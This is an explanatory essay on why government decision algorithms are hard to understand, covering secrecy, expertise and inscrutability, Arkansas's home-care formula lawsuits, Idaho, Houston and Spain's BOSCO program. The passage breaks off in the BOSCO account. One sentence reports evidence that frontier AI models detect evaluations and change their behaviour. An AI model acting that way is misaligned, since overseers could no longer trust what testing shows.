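# Institutional secrecy and technical inscrutability in government algorithms

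## What can make a government algorithm hard to understand?

An algorithm, such as long division, is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. A government algorithm is one that a public body uses, nearly always as software, to make or inform decisions about people. Some determine who gets a benefit and how much. Others select tax returns for inspection or families for a social worker to visit. Claimants often cannot tell how such a decision was made, and neither can the judges, journalists and officials who try to check it. This can happen for several reasons, each with a different remedy: the agency may keep the rules secret, the rules may be written in a programming language, there may be thousands of them, or no rule may exist in a form anyone could write down.

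An imaginary town pays a heating allowance. Working from the by-law, an official and a programmer write software that pays a household 40 a month if its monthly income is under 1,500 and somebody in it is over 65, and nothing otherwise. This is a hand-coded system, because people wrote its decision rules. The town also wants to find allowances it has paid in error, but its inspectors can visit only one household in fifty. So it collects ten thousand old files, each with a note of what an inspector found, and runs a program that searches for the combination of factors, such as income, age and changes of address, that best separates the mistaken payments from the correct ones. The result is a learned model, because a computer fitted its decision rule to data. People chose the data, the target and the method, but nobody wrote the rule. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), an essay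 on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, describes the two kinds of algorithm as built from the top down and from the bottom up.

### Burrell's three forms, and a fourth

Most later writing on the subject adapts a scheme from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, the second is technical illiteracy, and the third comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works.

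The simplest cause is institutional secrecy, where an agency or vendor could show how the system works but does not, usually arguing that the method is a trade secret or that people would cheat if they knew it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow opacity", because the party in power could find a justification for the decision if it wanted to. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish secrecy about how a system operates from secrecy about whether it exists. Secrecy about a system's existence is worse for a claimant, who cannot ask to see a score she has never heard of. They also point out that neither kind has much to do with computers, since a committee can keep its criteria secret too.

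Disclosure ends secrecy by giving people outside the agency and vendor the rules, code, model, data or test results, and it can be full or partial. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that three audiences each have a use for different information: the people about whom the system decides, the general public and the vendor's competitors. An agency could therefore give one audience information that it has reason to keep from another.

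Burrell uses "technical illiteracy" to mean a lack of expertise. The people affected by a system, or those who judge their appeals, cannot read it, although a specialist could. Even a judge with thirty years' experience may lack this expertise. The Philosophical Disquisitions essay mentions some remedies, including programming lessons in schools and specialist journalists who explain these systems to the public. These remedies would take years, so a claimant whose appeal is next month needs an expert's help.

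A specialist with access to an entire machine learning model can still fail to understand it. Selbst and Barocas explain this with a test borrowed from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A person understands a model, in a minimal sense, if she can work through it in her head from any set of inputs to the right output. Four mathematical properties determine how hard that is. In a linear model, a given change in an input always shifts the output by the same amount. In a monotonic model, raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. In a continuous model, the output has no sudden jumps. The fourth property, dimensionality, is the number of variables.

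Selbst and Barocas illustrate the problem with a real credit-scoring table that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those with between six months and about a year and a half got 30, and the next group, up to nearly three and a half years, got 27. Applicants needed at least seven and a half years to reach 39 again. The table is neither linear nor monotonic nor continuous, but it is short enough to memorize. Models become harder to understand when many such variables interact. Suppose a model has thirty yes-or-no inputs, far fewer than the thousands or tens of thousands of variables in the models Burrell was writing about. If it is linear, thirty weights and a cut-off describe it completely. If any combination of answers may matter in its own way, a complete description could need a separate entry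 for each of the 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, which is more than a billion.

A system is technically inscrutable when nobody can explain its workings in terms a person can follow, even with full access to it. Selbst and Barocas define inscrutability as rules too "complex, numerous, and interdependent" to comprehend. They note that people have long made this complaint about bureaucracies, as the word "byzantine" shows, though they think machine learning can go far beyond any bureaucracy. The head-simulation test does not depend on where the rules came from, so a benefits program that programmers have added to for decades could also fail it. This problem is code complexity, in which hand-written rules are so numerous, old or entangled that even experts with access struggle to say what they do. Burrell's scheme does not treat it as a separate category, and the Philosophical Disquisitions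 essay mentions messy code but classifies it as one layer of the opacity intrinsic to algorithms.

The old program seems to belong in a fourth category, separate from learned models, because its errors are corrected differently. A reader trying to trace the rules may find it just as hard to follow as a learned model, but somebody wrote each line, presumably for a reason. Often that reason is a section of a statute, which the reader can look up and compare with the code. If a line is wrong, a programmer can find it and change it. A weight in a fitted model is there only because it improved the fit, and correcting it usually means fitting the model again.

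### Rules one can state but not make sense of

Suppose the town's search for mistaken payments produces a short rule: visit every household that renewed its claim in the last two days of the month and has recently changed its telephone number. The rule is easy to apply, but nobody can say why such households would have more errors in their files, or whether it is fair to send an inspector to them because they match it.

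Selbst and Barocas call a rule "nonintuitive" when it relies on a relationship about which people have no intuition either way. They avoided "counterintuitive" because it suggests the opposite of what one expected. Their main complaint about the debate is that people confuse nonintuitive rules with inscrutable ones. An inscrutable system needs a sensible description of its rules, whereas a nonintuitive rule already has a description but needs an explanation of why it is as it is. Selbst and Barocas would look for that explanation in records of how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and dropped and the constraints they worked under. They think restricting models to genuine causes would help less than one might hope, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation.

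Documentation can show that developers took care, which gives some justification for a rule but does not show that the rule is right. People who rely on intuition can also approve a rule too easily. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a hand-coded rule that refuses a benefit to anyone continuously unemployed for more than six months. The rule is easy to read and looks neutral, but it may discriminate against women who have taken maternity leave. Because the fault lies in how the rule affects actual applicants, it could be found by an outcome audit, which compares a system's decisions with the law or the facts without reading its code.

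### Five types of system

Rystrøm and colleagues sort systems into five classes, intended for use in public administration. They separate two kinds of system only when the technical difference changes what somebody can do with them. Random forests and neural networks belong to the same class because the difference between them doesn't affect an appeal.

| Type | Source of the decision rule | Position of an auditor | Position of a citizen |
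|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People wrote it | Can trace a decision through the rules, if they are not too many | Can dispute a particular rule, once she knows it |
| Glass-box | Fitted to data, but simple enough for experts to read | Can inspect the variables and their weights | Can contest the logic with an expert's help, though responsibility blurs between model, data, designer and user |
| Black-box | Fitted to data, and too complex for useful inspection | Has to test behaviour from outside | Gets at best an approximate explanation, and has little to contest |
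| General-purpose | An outside provider trained a broad model, which the agency adapts | Has to examine the provider's model and practices as well as the agency's use of them | Can put questions in ordinary language, but the answers may not reflect the real basis of a decision |
| Agentic | A general-purpose model with tools, acting over many steps | Has to monitor the system while it runs | May face less paperwork, but finds it harder to trace an outcome to a responsible person |

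A short scoring formula is a typical glass-box model, and a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a general-purpose system. The five classes overlap. General-purpose systems are a subset of black-box systems, and agentic systems are usually general-purpose ones with additions. For anyone who wants to read the decision rule, the main divide is between glass-box and black-box models, and the classes in the last two rows mainly change who holds the model and when it has to be checked. Even that divide is a matter of degree. Rystrøm and colleagues concede that a linear regression with thousands of variables can be too much for a person to take in, even though its method is glass-box. People also use "black box" in a different sense, for systems that are merely secret.

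The table has no row for secrecy because any of the five it lists may be secret. A system is legible if a competent person with access to it can read it, and many legible systems are kept secret.

Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found that 50 of them gave too little detail to tell which of the five types of system they had studied. If anything, this figure is low, because a second coder could overturn a judgment that a paper was too vague but could not add one. Much of what scholars have concluded about "AI" in government may therefore apply to some types of system but not others.

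Scholars disagree somewhat about whether agencies need black-box models. Rystrøm and colleagues regard a trade-off between flexibility and readability as technically inevitable. Cofone and Strandburg accept the trade-off but hold that choosing a readable model often reduces performance only slightly. Both can be right, because limiting a model's complexity can never improve its best possible fit to the data but may barely worsen it. When the difference is that small, inscrutability is the agency's choice, and Cofone and Strandburg warn that an agency may find it a convenient way to avoid accountability.

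### The publication test

Suppose the town published the code, the model, the data and the manuals. One way to tell the obstacles apart is to ask who could then explain why a particular widow lost her allowance or got a visit from an inspector.

If the system is the two-condition rule about income and age, and the town had refused to show it, Mrs Hale can explain the decision herself once she sees the rule. Secrecy was the only obstacle, and a disclosure law or a court order is enough to remove it.

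The allowance may instead depend on a points formula in a page of program code. A statistician could explain the formula in an afternoon, but Mrs Hale and the appeal judge could not understand it from the code. She needs someone on her side who can read it, or a letter explaining in plain words which figures counted and by how much. Even then, the decision may not have a single reason. Taylor imagined a credit score that adds up points for eight factors. Selbst and Barocas observe that if an applicant falls one point short, the lender could list all eight as principal reasons for the refusal.

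Suppose a town calculates an allowance using nine thousand rules that four generations of programmers have patched. A current programmer can run one resident's file through the system, log each step and list the forty rules that applied. Each rule has a name and some meaning. But the programmer may not know whether rule 212 was ever supposed to override rule 4,038, or what the system will decide for the resident's neighbour. Publishing the code would therefore let people trace a single decision without understanding the system as a whole. The town has to document and simplify the code and, in the meantime, test it on made-up households for which it already knows the right answer.

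The inspector's visit is harder to explain if it was decided by the votes of five hundred decision trees fitted to old files. The log still records the path through each tree and the vote count, but it contains no reason that Mrs Hale could dispute. If the system is published, outsiders can still change one entry in her file and see whether the flag disappears, or audit the outcomes of a thousand files. Cofone and Strandburg add that a statement of the system's objectives or training data allows real scrutiny of a model that nobody can explain. To get an explanation, the town would have to replace the trees with a glass-box model or hope for progress in interpretability, the research that tries to explain a learned model's behaviour from its internal workings.

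If the rule about renewal dates and telephone numbers prompted the inspector's visit, no one could explain why the rule is a good one, even though everyone could identify it. Seeing more code would not help, but the developers' records might.

Actual systems often combine several of these obstacles. A black-box score may feed into a hand-coded calculator, and an agency may keep both secret, so outsiders cannot tell which other obstacles they face until the secrecy ends. In disputes such as the one over the formula Arkansas used to cut home-care hours, identifying the right obstacle matters because a training course for judges does not remove a trade-secret claim. One can measure the harm from a wrong guess by the time to correction, which runs from the first documented complaint until somebody fixes the fault or stops the system.

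*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) similarly asks whether disclosure would be sufficient for each of six kinds of opacity. Rost rates it sufficient for commercial secrecy, but only "partially" so where the volume of material overwhelms reviewers, as when a regulator has to monitor more than a thousand devices rather than one complex program. The ratings are a single analyst's, and Rost offers them as hypotheses. They do show that the publication test assumes a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is examining it. This is true of a benefits calculator, but Rost cites evidence that recent frontier AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and rates disclosure insufficient for them.

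## What went wrong with Arkansas's care-hours formula, and why did it take a lawsuit to find out?

In January 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person should get, and gave the decision to a computer program. The care was paid for by ARChoices, a scheme within Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. ARChoices funds aides who help elderly and disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours a week. That year an assessor asked her the usual questions, typed the answers into a computer and told her she would get 32. Her condition had not improved, and by Dobbs's account neither she nor the assessor quite understood what had happened.

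### How the formula set the hours

Until 2013, a nurse asked about 30 questions and then chose the number of care hours, according to *ARChoices*, a handout that the non-profit law office Legal Aid of Arkansas wrote for people facing cuts. That year the state's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced ArPath, a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours. From 2016, nurses continued to ask the questions, but a method called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) turned the answers into hours. DHS says federal officials had approved the ARChoices programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. State officials also said the old system invited favouritism, though recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of it.

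InterRAI, a non-profit coalition of health researchers, designed the method. Its president, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, had begun developing such tools for nursing homes in the 1980s. A private vendor, the Center for Information Management, turned the method into software for Arkansas.

RUGs is a decision tree, a flowchart in which each answer determines the next question. It prints out on about 20 pages and uses only about 60 of the items on the questionnaire, including diagnoses such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, treatments such as dialysis, symptoms such as fever, and everyday activities. Nurses score the activities from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent, with 3 meaning "limited assistance" and 4 "extensive assistance". Every path through the tree ends in one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group gets the same weekly hours. RUGs sets the relative amounts of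 care, so one group might get twice as much as another, but Arkansas decided how many hours each group would get. According to Legal Aid, DHS admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set those hours.

An example with invented numbers and a much simpler tree shows how one score can matter so much. Mr Reed needs no ventilator and has none of the listed diagnoses, so his group depends on his scores for four activities: moving in bed, getting on and off the toilet, cleaning himself there, and eating. If he scores 4 or more on at least three of them, he joins a group that gets 37 hours of care a week. Otherwise he joins one that gets 28. He scores 4, 4, 4 and 2, and gets 37 hours. A year later another nurse decides that he needs limited rather than extensive help with cleaning himself, which lowers that score to 3. He loses nine hours a week, or 39 a month. He would lose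 the same hours even if he had also become completely unable to turn over in bed, raising his first score to 6. His total would then have risen from 14 to 15, which suggests that he needs slightly more help.

In Arkansas, too, some people lost dozens of care hours a month because they scored a 3 instead of a 4 on any one of a handful of items. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid attorney who brought the lawsuits, said even catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours by sending them down a different branch of the algorithm. Fries denied this and said the algorithm accounted for pneumonia, but he accepted that such systems always have problem cases at the margin.

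It is hard to say how many people lost hours, and DHS told the court that it did not regularly keep statistics on the cuts. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a court filing in which a DHS nurse manager counted 2,643 reassessments from January 1 to May 1, 2016. Hours stayed the same or rose in 53 percent of them, which leaves about 1,240 reductions. Legal Aid's handout cites a DHS review from May 2016 that found cuts for 47 percent of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people. The matching percentages suggest that both figures come from the same count. If so, the 4,000 is a projection from the programme's first four months to the whole programme. Most of the hundred or so people who came to Legal Aid had been receiving 40 hours a week or more and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of them, but people with small cuts had less reason to come.

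### The faults and who found them

Some of the errors came from how assessors filled in the questionnaire, so nobody could have found them by reading the code. De Liban's list of "algorithmic absurdities" included an amputee whom an assessor had recorded as having no foot problems. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette also reported on Bennie King, a 79-year-old man with kidney and heart disease. In March 2015 a nurse found that he needed extensive help moving from his bed to his wheelchair. Ten months later the same nurse, using the same questionnaire, found that he did not, and DHS decided to remove him from the programme. She testified that relatives had helped him answer the first time, and that the result could depend on whether he had just had dialysis. A hearing officer reversed DHS's decision.

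A federal trial in October 2016 exposed a fault in the software. The case concerned the care hours of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Fries was explaining the method to the court when De Liban asked whether he could sort a person's assessment into a group himself. Fries said he could, given a little time, and worked through Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the program had been using the wrong calculation and said DHS would restore Jacobs's hours. De Liban told the judge that "no one in their agency caught it until we initiated federal litigation".

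The vendor had used a version of the method that did not account for diabetes. In a later report to the state, Fries estimated that this had harmed about 19 percent of beneficiaries, but he did not accept that it was an error. He said that New York used the same version and that the choice between the two was a "very, very marginal call", although his report rated the more common version a "slightly better" match for Arkansas. The vendor's president also said that, as far as the company knew, it had been doing things the right way. Both versions may well be defensible, but the state's own lawyer had called the calculation a mistake, so Arkansas was apparently running a version it had never knowingly chosen. More than a year after the trial, an official still believed that the program was not counting diabetes.

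The error with cerebral palsy was less disputable, because the vendor had coded the condition wrongly. This gave hundreds of people incorrect results, mostly lowering their hours, and the vendor's president called it "an error on our part". In internal emails, DHS officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cut. De Liban asked how anyone could appeal over a software fault that the department itself had missed. One official eventually wrote that the department had been "effectively notified" that people had gone without care they needed, and that compensating them felt right. That wording may mean that someone outside DHS discovered the problem.

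The two faults together affected too few people to explain cuts to nearly half of a programme of more than 8,000. Many recipients lost care because the formula worked as designed, with the hours Arkansas had chosen. Upturn's *Calculated Need* links to other Upturn research that describes eligibility algorithms for home care as political and budgetary tools, and the Arkansas numbers fit that description at least in part. Fries criticised how the state introduced the method. He said he had advised it to protect existing recipients or reduce their hours gradually, and called what it did instead "really stupid".

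Individual appeals revealed little of this. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. Legal Aid's handout told anyone whose notice did not explain the cut to open the hearing by asking the officer to dismiss it, because they could not know what they had to prove. That argument could restore one person's hours without anyone checking the calculation.

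Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood, a man with cerebral palsy, sued together after DHS tried to cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35 and his from 56 to 32, Davis reports in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Ledgerwood won his appeal in June 2016 because the department had not adequately explained the cut, and the court dismissed him from the suit. Jacobs's son dropped her appeal so that the suit could continue. DHS later argued that she would have won the appeal. If so, she would have kept her hours, and Fries might never have been asked to sort her answers.

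The trial was expensive for a dispute over 11 hours of care a week. Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees at $200 an hour, or about 758 hours of work. The judge awarded half, partly because he thought some of the work was unnecessary. He allowed the fees for all the depositions (sworn pretrial interviews) because the lawyers had to work out "complicated facts in a hurry".

### What the courts ruled on

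Legal Aid had filed the federal suit on May 2, 2016. In July the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), told DHS not to reduce Jacobs's benefits before a final decision, but declined to stop the department using ArPath. After the trial, in November 2016, the court ruled against Jacobs's claim that the state has to award benefits by "ascertainable standards", meaning rules people can find out. It accepted her claim about notice, that DHS had not properly told her why it was cutting her hours. In the fee order in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2017), the judge wrote that the claim she had lost "was the core of the case".

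The court ordered DHS to explain benefit cuts to recipients in plain written terms, refer to the method, and be as specific about their health as was reasonably practicable. It did not order the department to stop using the formula. DHS then began listing in its notices the answers that had changed from one year to the next. Dobbs briefly got her hours back after the ruling, but lost them again once DHS had changed its notices. The department restored them during her appeal, at about the time the cerebral palsy fault became known.

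Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court in January 2017, arguing that the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) had adopted the formula without properly telling the public. State law requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice of a new rule and to take comments. According to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, nothing in the public notice for ARChoices revealed that the state would set care hours differently, and DHS assured people already on the programme by letter that their services would stay the same. DHS's *Financial Impact Statement* for the rule justifies it by the efficiency of merging two older programmes and by a pay rise for care providers. According to Legal Aid, Craig Cloud, the official who completed that form, later testified that he did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody at DHS who could explain it.

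In February 2017, Judge Wendell Griffen ordered DHS not to reduce the seven plaintiffs' hours under RUGs. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order that November. On May 14, 2018, Griffen barred the department from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. DHS then adopted an emergency rule, listed in the Arkansas Secretary of State's *Arkansas Administrative Rules* as "Resource Utilization Groups (RUGS) Overview" and filed on May 18, more than two years after the formula began setting hours. Griffen suspended this rule and held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019 by five votes to two.

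The ban also delayed care for new enrollees. DHS argued that without the formula it had no approved way to assess anybody. Legal Aid wanted DHS to return to nurses' judgment, but a federal Medicaid official wrote in June 2018 that the state "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate the hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban replied that the official had answered a one-sided letter. By the end of August, 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for hours. "If you have zero hours right now, 30 hours still goes a long way", the head of one local agency on ageing told the newspaper, though he agreed that the earlier cuts had been wrong.

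DHS then held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen lifted the ban on October 8, 2018. He had objected to how the state adopted the algorithm, and he allowed it back once the state had followed the procedure. None of these rulings rested on the algorithm's arithmetic, so it is misleading to say, as the plaintiffs' side does in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, that a court threw it out.

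The hearings did give recipients a chance to be heard. A legislative panel approved the rule in September, but one of its chairmen told recipients that RUGs was "not the system we want". DHS was already working on a replacement, so it is hard to say how much their testimony mattered. DHS began using a different method in January 2019, three years after the formula first set anyone's hours.

### A simpler method with the same bad letters

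Under the new system, the Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA), nurses from the company Optum asked the questions and an algorithm sorted people into tiers. The department proposed to calculate hours from the estimated minutes of help a person needed, with yearly limits on cost. This method is easier to explain than a decision tree with 23 endings. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* says the system was less complex technically but classed 30 percent of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care.

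The disputes moved from how the state calculated hours to how it treated people who objected. Medicaid rules entitle recipients who appeal in time to keep their benefits until the hearing. Ginger Elder, who had been getting more than 30 hours a week, asked for this and still lost her care for about two months in 2019. DHS admitted cutting off her and two other plaintiffs but said it was a mistake. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), let their case go ahead. One plaintiff also complained that her notice, sent after three years of litigation over the old formula, did not properly explain the reduction, and the judges saw "no fundamental difference" between her claim and Jacobs's. Arkansas then settled for almost $500,000 and promised to improve its notices, fix its appeals process and keep key statistics, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

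### Secrecy, complexity or lack of expertise?

The first obstacle was institutional secrecy. Arkansas mostly did not tell people that it used a formula, whereas Idaho refused to disclose its home-care formula by claiming it was a trade secret. When Arkansas recipients asked their nurses about the cuts, the nurses said the computer had made them. De Liban learned that there was an algorithm only after he sued. The federal agreement behind ARChoices did mention the assessment tool, so a determined reader might have found some sign of the algorithm there, but few people whose care has just been cut would think to look.

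The flowchart made no sense to De Liban at first, and neither the nurses nor Cloud knew how it worked. The problem was a lack of expertise, since Fries could sort a real person's answers by hand during a court hearing. It was unusually bad here because the department that ran the system lacked the expertise too. Fries thought people could live with this. He said his washing machine was not simple either, and that at some point the public would have to trust that "a bunch of smart people" had found the smart way to do it. But the program in use was not the one Fries expected, so trusting the designers would not have helped Jacobs.

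Twenty pages of branches are too much for most people to follow, but they are at most a mild case of code complexity. An expert could read RUGs, so it was not technically inscrutable. Still, publishing the flowchart would not by itself have revealed either software fault, because both were places where the vendor's program departed from the method. To find them, someone had to put a real person's answers through the method and compare the result with the computer's. DHS could have done this in 2015 with a few dozen old files and an afternoon of Fries's time.

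### Nebraska and Australia

Other governments face similar disputes. The National Health Law Program's page *Abigail Coursolle* lists a May 2026 lawsuit against Nebraska over a new assessment system that uses an algorithm to cut Medicaid home care.

Australia's government plans to use an assessment tool on a much larger scale. The Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN) would determine funding for 800,000 disabled people in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) reports that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the tool, although the government calls it the gold standard. She adds that it may legally count as a medical device, and that nobody has asked Australia's medical regulator to approve it. Her report relies on an anonymous tip and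 one researcher's Senate submission, so these claims are still allegations.

Like Arkansas's system, the Australian plan moves a decision about care from a professional's judgment to a scored questionnaire. The timing is better, since critics are raising doubts in parliament before the tool has set anyone's funding. But validating the tool would not be enough to prevent similar errors. InterRAI's tools had decades of research behind them, and Arkansas still went wrong in the vendor's software, the table of hours and the letters to recipients. Whether Australia repeats this depends more on whether the government publishes how scores determine funding, and whether somebody checks the finished program against cases worked out by hand.

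## On what grounds do agencies and vendors withhold algorithms, and do the grounds hold up?

Arkansas never had to defend withholding its care-hours formula, because few people knew to ask for it. An agency that refuses a direct request usually has to give a reason. Cofone and Strandburg find three common ones: disclosure would reveal trade secrets, it would help people cheat, or nobody could understand the system. Governments often add that publishing code would help hackers. Inscrutability is a poor reason for secrecy, since an agency can publish the purpose and test results of a model that nobody can read. The serious disputes are about trade secrets, cheating and security.

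### Trade secrets

American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets. The argument for secrecy is that a company would have little reason to spend years developing a scoring system if a rival could copy it as soon as an agency published it. Secrecy gives the company time to earn its money back. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument but say it depends on who paid for the work. When officials write the software themselves, the public has already paid, and there are no sales from which to recover the cost. When an agency commissions a custom system, the developer can include its costs in the price. The argument has force only for a product that a vendor developed at its own risk and sells to many customers. Even then, being first to market or holding a patent may protect the vendor well enough.

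Cofone and Strandburg also think secrecy can last too long. Competitors normally discover a trade secret by taking the product apart or by inventing the same thing independently. But they can't take apart a program that runs only on one agency's servers, so the vendor may keep its advantage long after it has recovered its investment.

Idaho made an especially weak trade secret claim. The state's Medicaid programme uses a formula to set a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who gets help to live outside an institution. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not explain why. Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, who represented the recipients in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, said in a 2017 interview with the ACLU that the state had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Idaho was not selling disability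 budgets, so it had no obvious competitor to keep the formula from.

The plaintiffs' experts could read the formula once the lawsuit forced its disclosure. It was a glass-box model, which the state had fitted to its own past records, and those records were flawed. Eppink said the state had discarded about two-thirds of them because of data-entry mistakes and values that made no sense, then fitted the formula to the rest. Eppink also said the state used the formula even though its own tests had shown uneven results across regions. In 2016 a federal judge, B. Lynn Winmill, ruled that the formula produced arbitrary budgets and so violated the constitutional right to due process, which protects people from losing benefits unfairly. In a settlement the following year, the state agreed to develop a replacement. The secrecy had protected no worthwhile investment, and it had kept recipients from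 arguing that the data was bad.

Houston's school district, or at least its supplier, had a better claim to secrecy. The district judged teachers partly by scores from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), which the software company SAS sells to school systems in several states. EVAAS estimates how much a teacher contributed to her pupils' test results by comparing their progress with the state average. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept the code secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The district also told teachers that it could not promptly correct a single wrong score, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis, which might change their colleagues' scores too.

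The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith accepted that SAS was entitled to protect its trade secrets. But he reasoned that if secrecy left teachers no way to check their scores, the proper remedy was to stop the district from using the scores to make such decisions. He allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. Smith's approach makes the agency bear the consequences of choosing to buy a product it could not check, which seems right. It does not help a public body that wants to keep using the product and is willing to have somebody check it.

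European law lets a neutral party examine a claimed trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, and the credit agency, citing trade secrets, would not fully explain the result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not use it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation in that case. National law cannot decide the matter in the company's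 favour in advance.

The EU rules on automated decisions apply to public bodies as well as companies, so the judgment weakens any agency's blanket claim of trade secrecy. But the judgment only entitles people to an explanation of the decision in their own case. An Idaho recipient with the same right might have learned which of her answers lowered her budget, but not about the discarded records.

### The fear that people will game the rules

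Some rules stop working once people know them. If a tax office announced that it inspected only returns claiming more than 5,000 in travel expenses, many people would claim 4,900 to avoid inspection. Cofone and Strandburg cite a real example from research by Möhlmann and colleagues, in which Uber drivers used online forums to coordinate against the company's algorithm while the company kept changing it to stop them.

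Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk only if four conditions hold together:

- The system relies on a loose proxy, a stand-in for what the agency really wants to know, so that people can look eligible without being eligible.
- The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they would gain.
- The change does not make them any more eligible in fact.

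The last condition matters because people often respond to a rule by doing what the agency wants. For example, an applicant who gets a doctor's letter because she learned that she needs one is not cheating.

Cofone and Strandburg give the example of how New York City assigns children to public schools. A matching algorithm combines priority rules with a random number for each child, and they say the city has not disclosed the process to families. Officials cite trade secrecy and the danger that parents would game the algorithm. Parents cannot improve a random number, so the city could explain how it uses the numbers without any risk of gaming. Parents could, however, change the order in which they list schools. If a particular order did improve a child's chances, secrecy would not stop families from looking for it, but it would give an advantage to those with the time and contacts to find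 it.

Arkansas could have made a stronger case than New York. If a recipient knew that a score of 4 rather than 3 for using the toilet was worth several hours of care a week, she would have a reason to exaggerate, and a nurse who visits once a year might not be able to tell. All four conditions could hold. But the same knowledge would let an honest recipient notice when a nurse had recorded the wrong score, as some Arkansas assessors did. Cofone and Strandburg count such corrections as a benefit of disclosure. Whether the corrections outweigh the exaggeration depends on how often each happens, which a state could estimate by sending a second nurse to reassess a sample of people.

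The fear of gaming is most convincing when the state is looking for people who are hiding something. Kroll and colleagues, quoted by Cofone and Strandburg, say the process for choosing tax returns to audit may have to stay partly secret. Cofone and Strandburg suggest disclosing the exploitable parts to an auditor instead of the public. They add that much is safe to publish even here, because taxpayers cannot alter the system's objectives, the type of model or the data its designers used.

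### Security and Spain's BOSCO program

Spanish courts spent years considering the security argument in a dispute over BOSCO, a program that checks whether people qualify for the *bono social*, an electricity discount for vulnerable consumers. People apply to their electricity company, and BOSCO shows the company whether they meet the conditions but not why.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit that investigates public bodies, had built a calculator with the country's market regulator so that people could check their own eligibility. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes the rules as extremely complex. Techdirt's *Do Citizens Have A Right To See The Algorithms* reports that the calculator's answers did not always match the government's decisions. Dozens of people whose applications had been wrongly refused telephoned Civio, according to the Digital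 Freedom Fund's *Fighting for Algorithmic Transparency in Spain*. In 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's specifications, test results and source code, and got no answer.

Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The documents showed that BOSCO was turning down eligible people. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* gives the example of a widowed pensioner who applied on the basis of low income. If her income was over the limit, she might still qualify because of her status, but BOSCO would reject her automatically. Civio found errors without seeing any code, first by comparing decisions with its own reading of the law and then from the design documents. It wanted the code to confirm what it had found and look for other faults.

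It is unclear how many people these errors affected. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, while the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Techdirt gives about 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million households. Most eligible people missed out by either count, but the difficult application process and poor information also contributed. Neither source separates their effects from BOSCO's.

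The grounds for withholding the BOSCO code changed during the case. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that the transparency council rejected the ministry's security arguments in 2019 and relied on intellectual property alone. AlgorithmWatch repeatedly asked the ministry whose copyright it was protecting and got no concrete answer. In December 2021 a court restored security as a second ground for refusal, and the National High Court agreed in April 2024.

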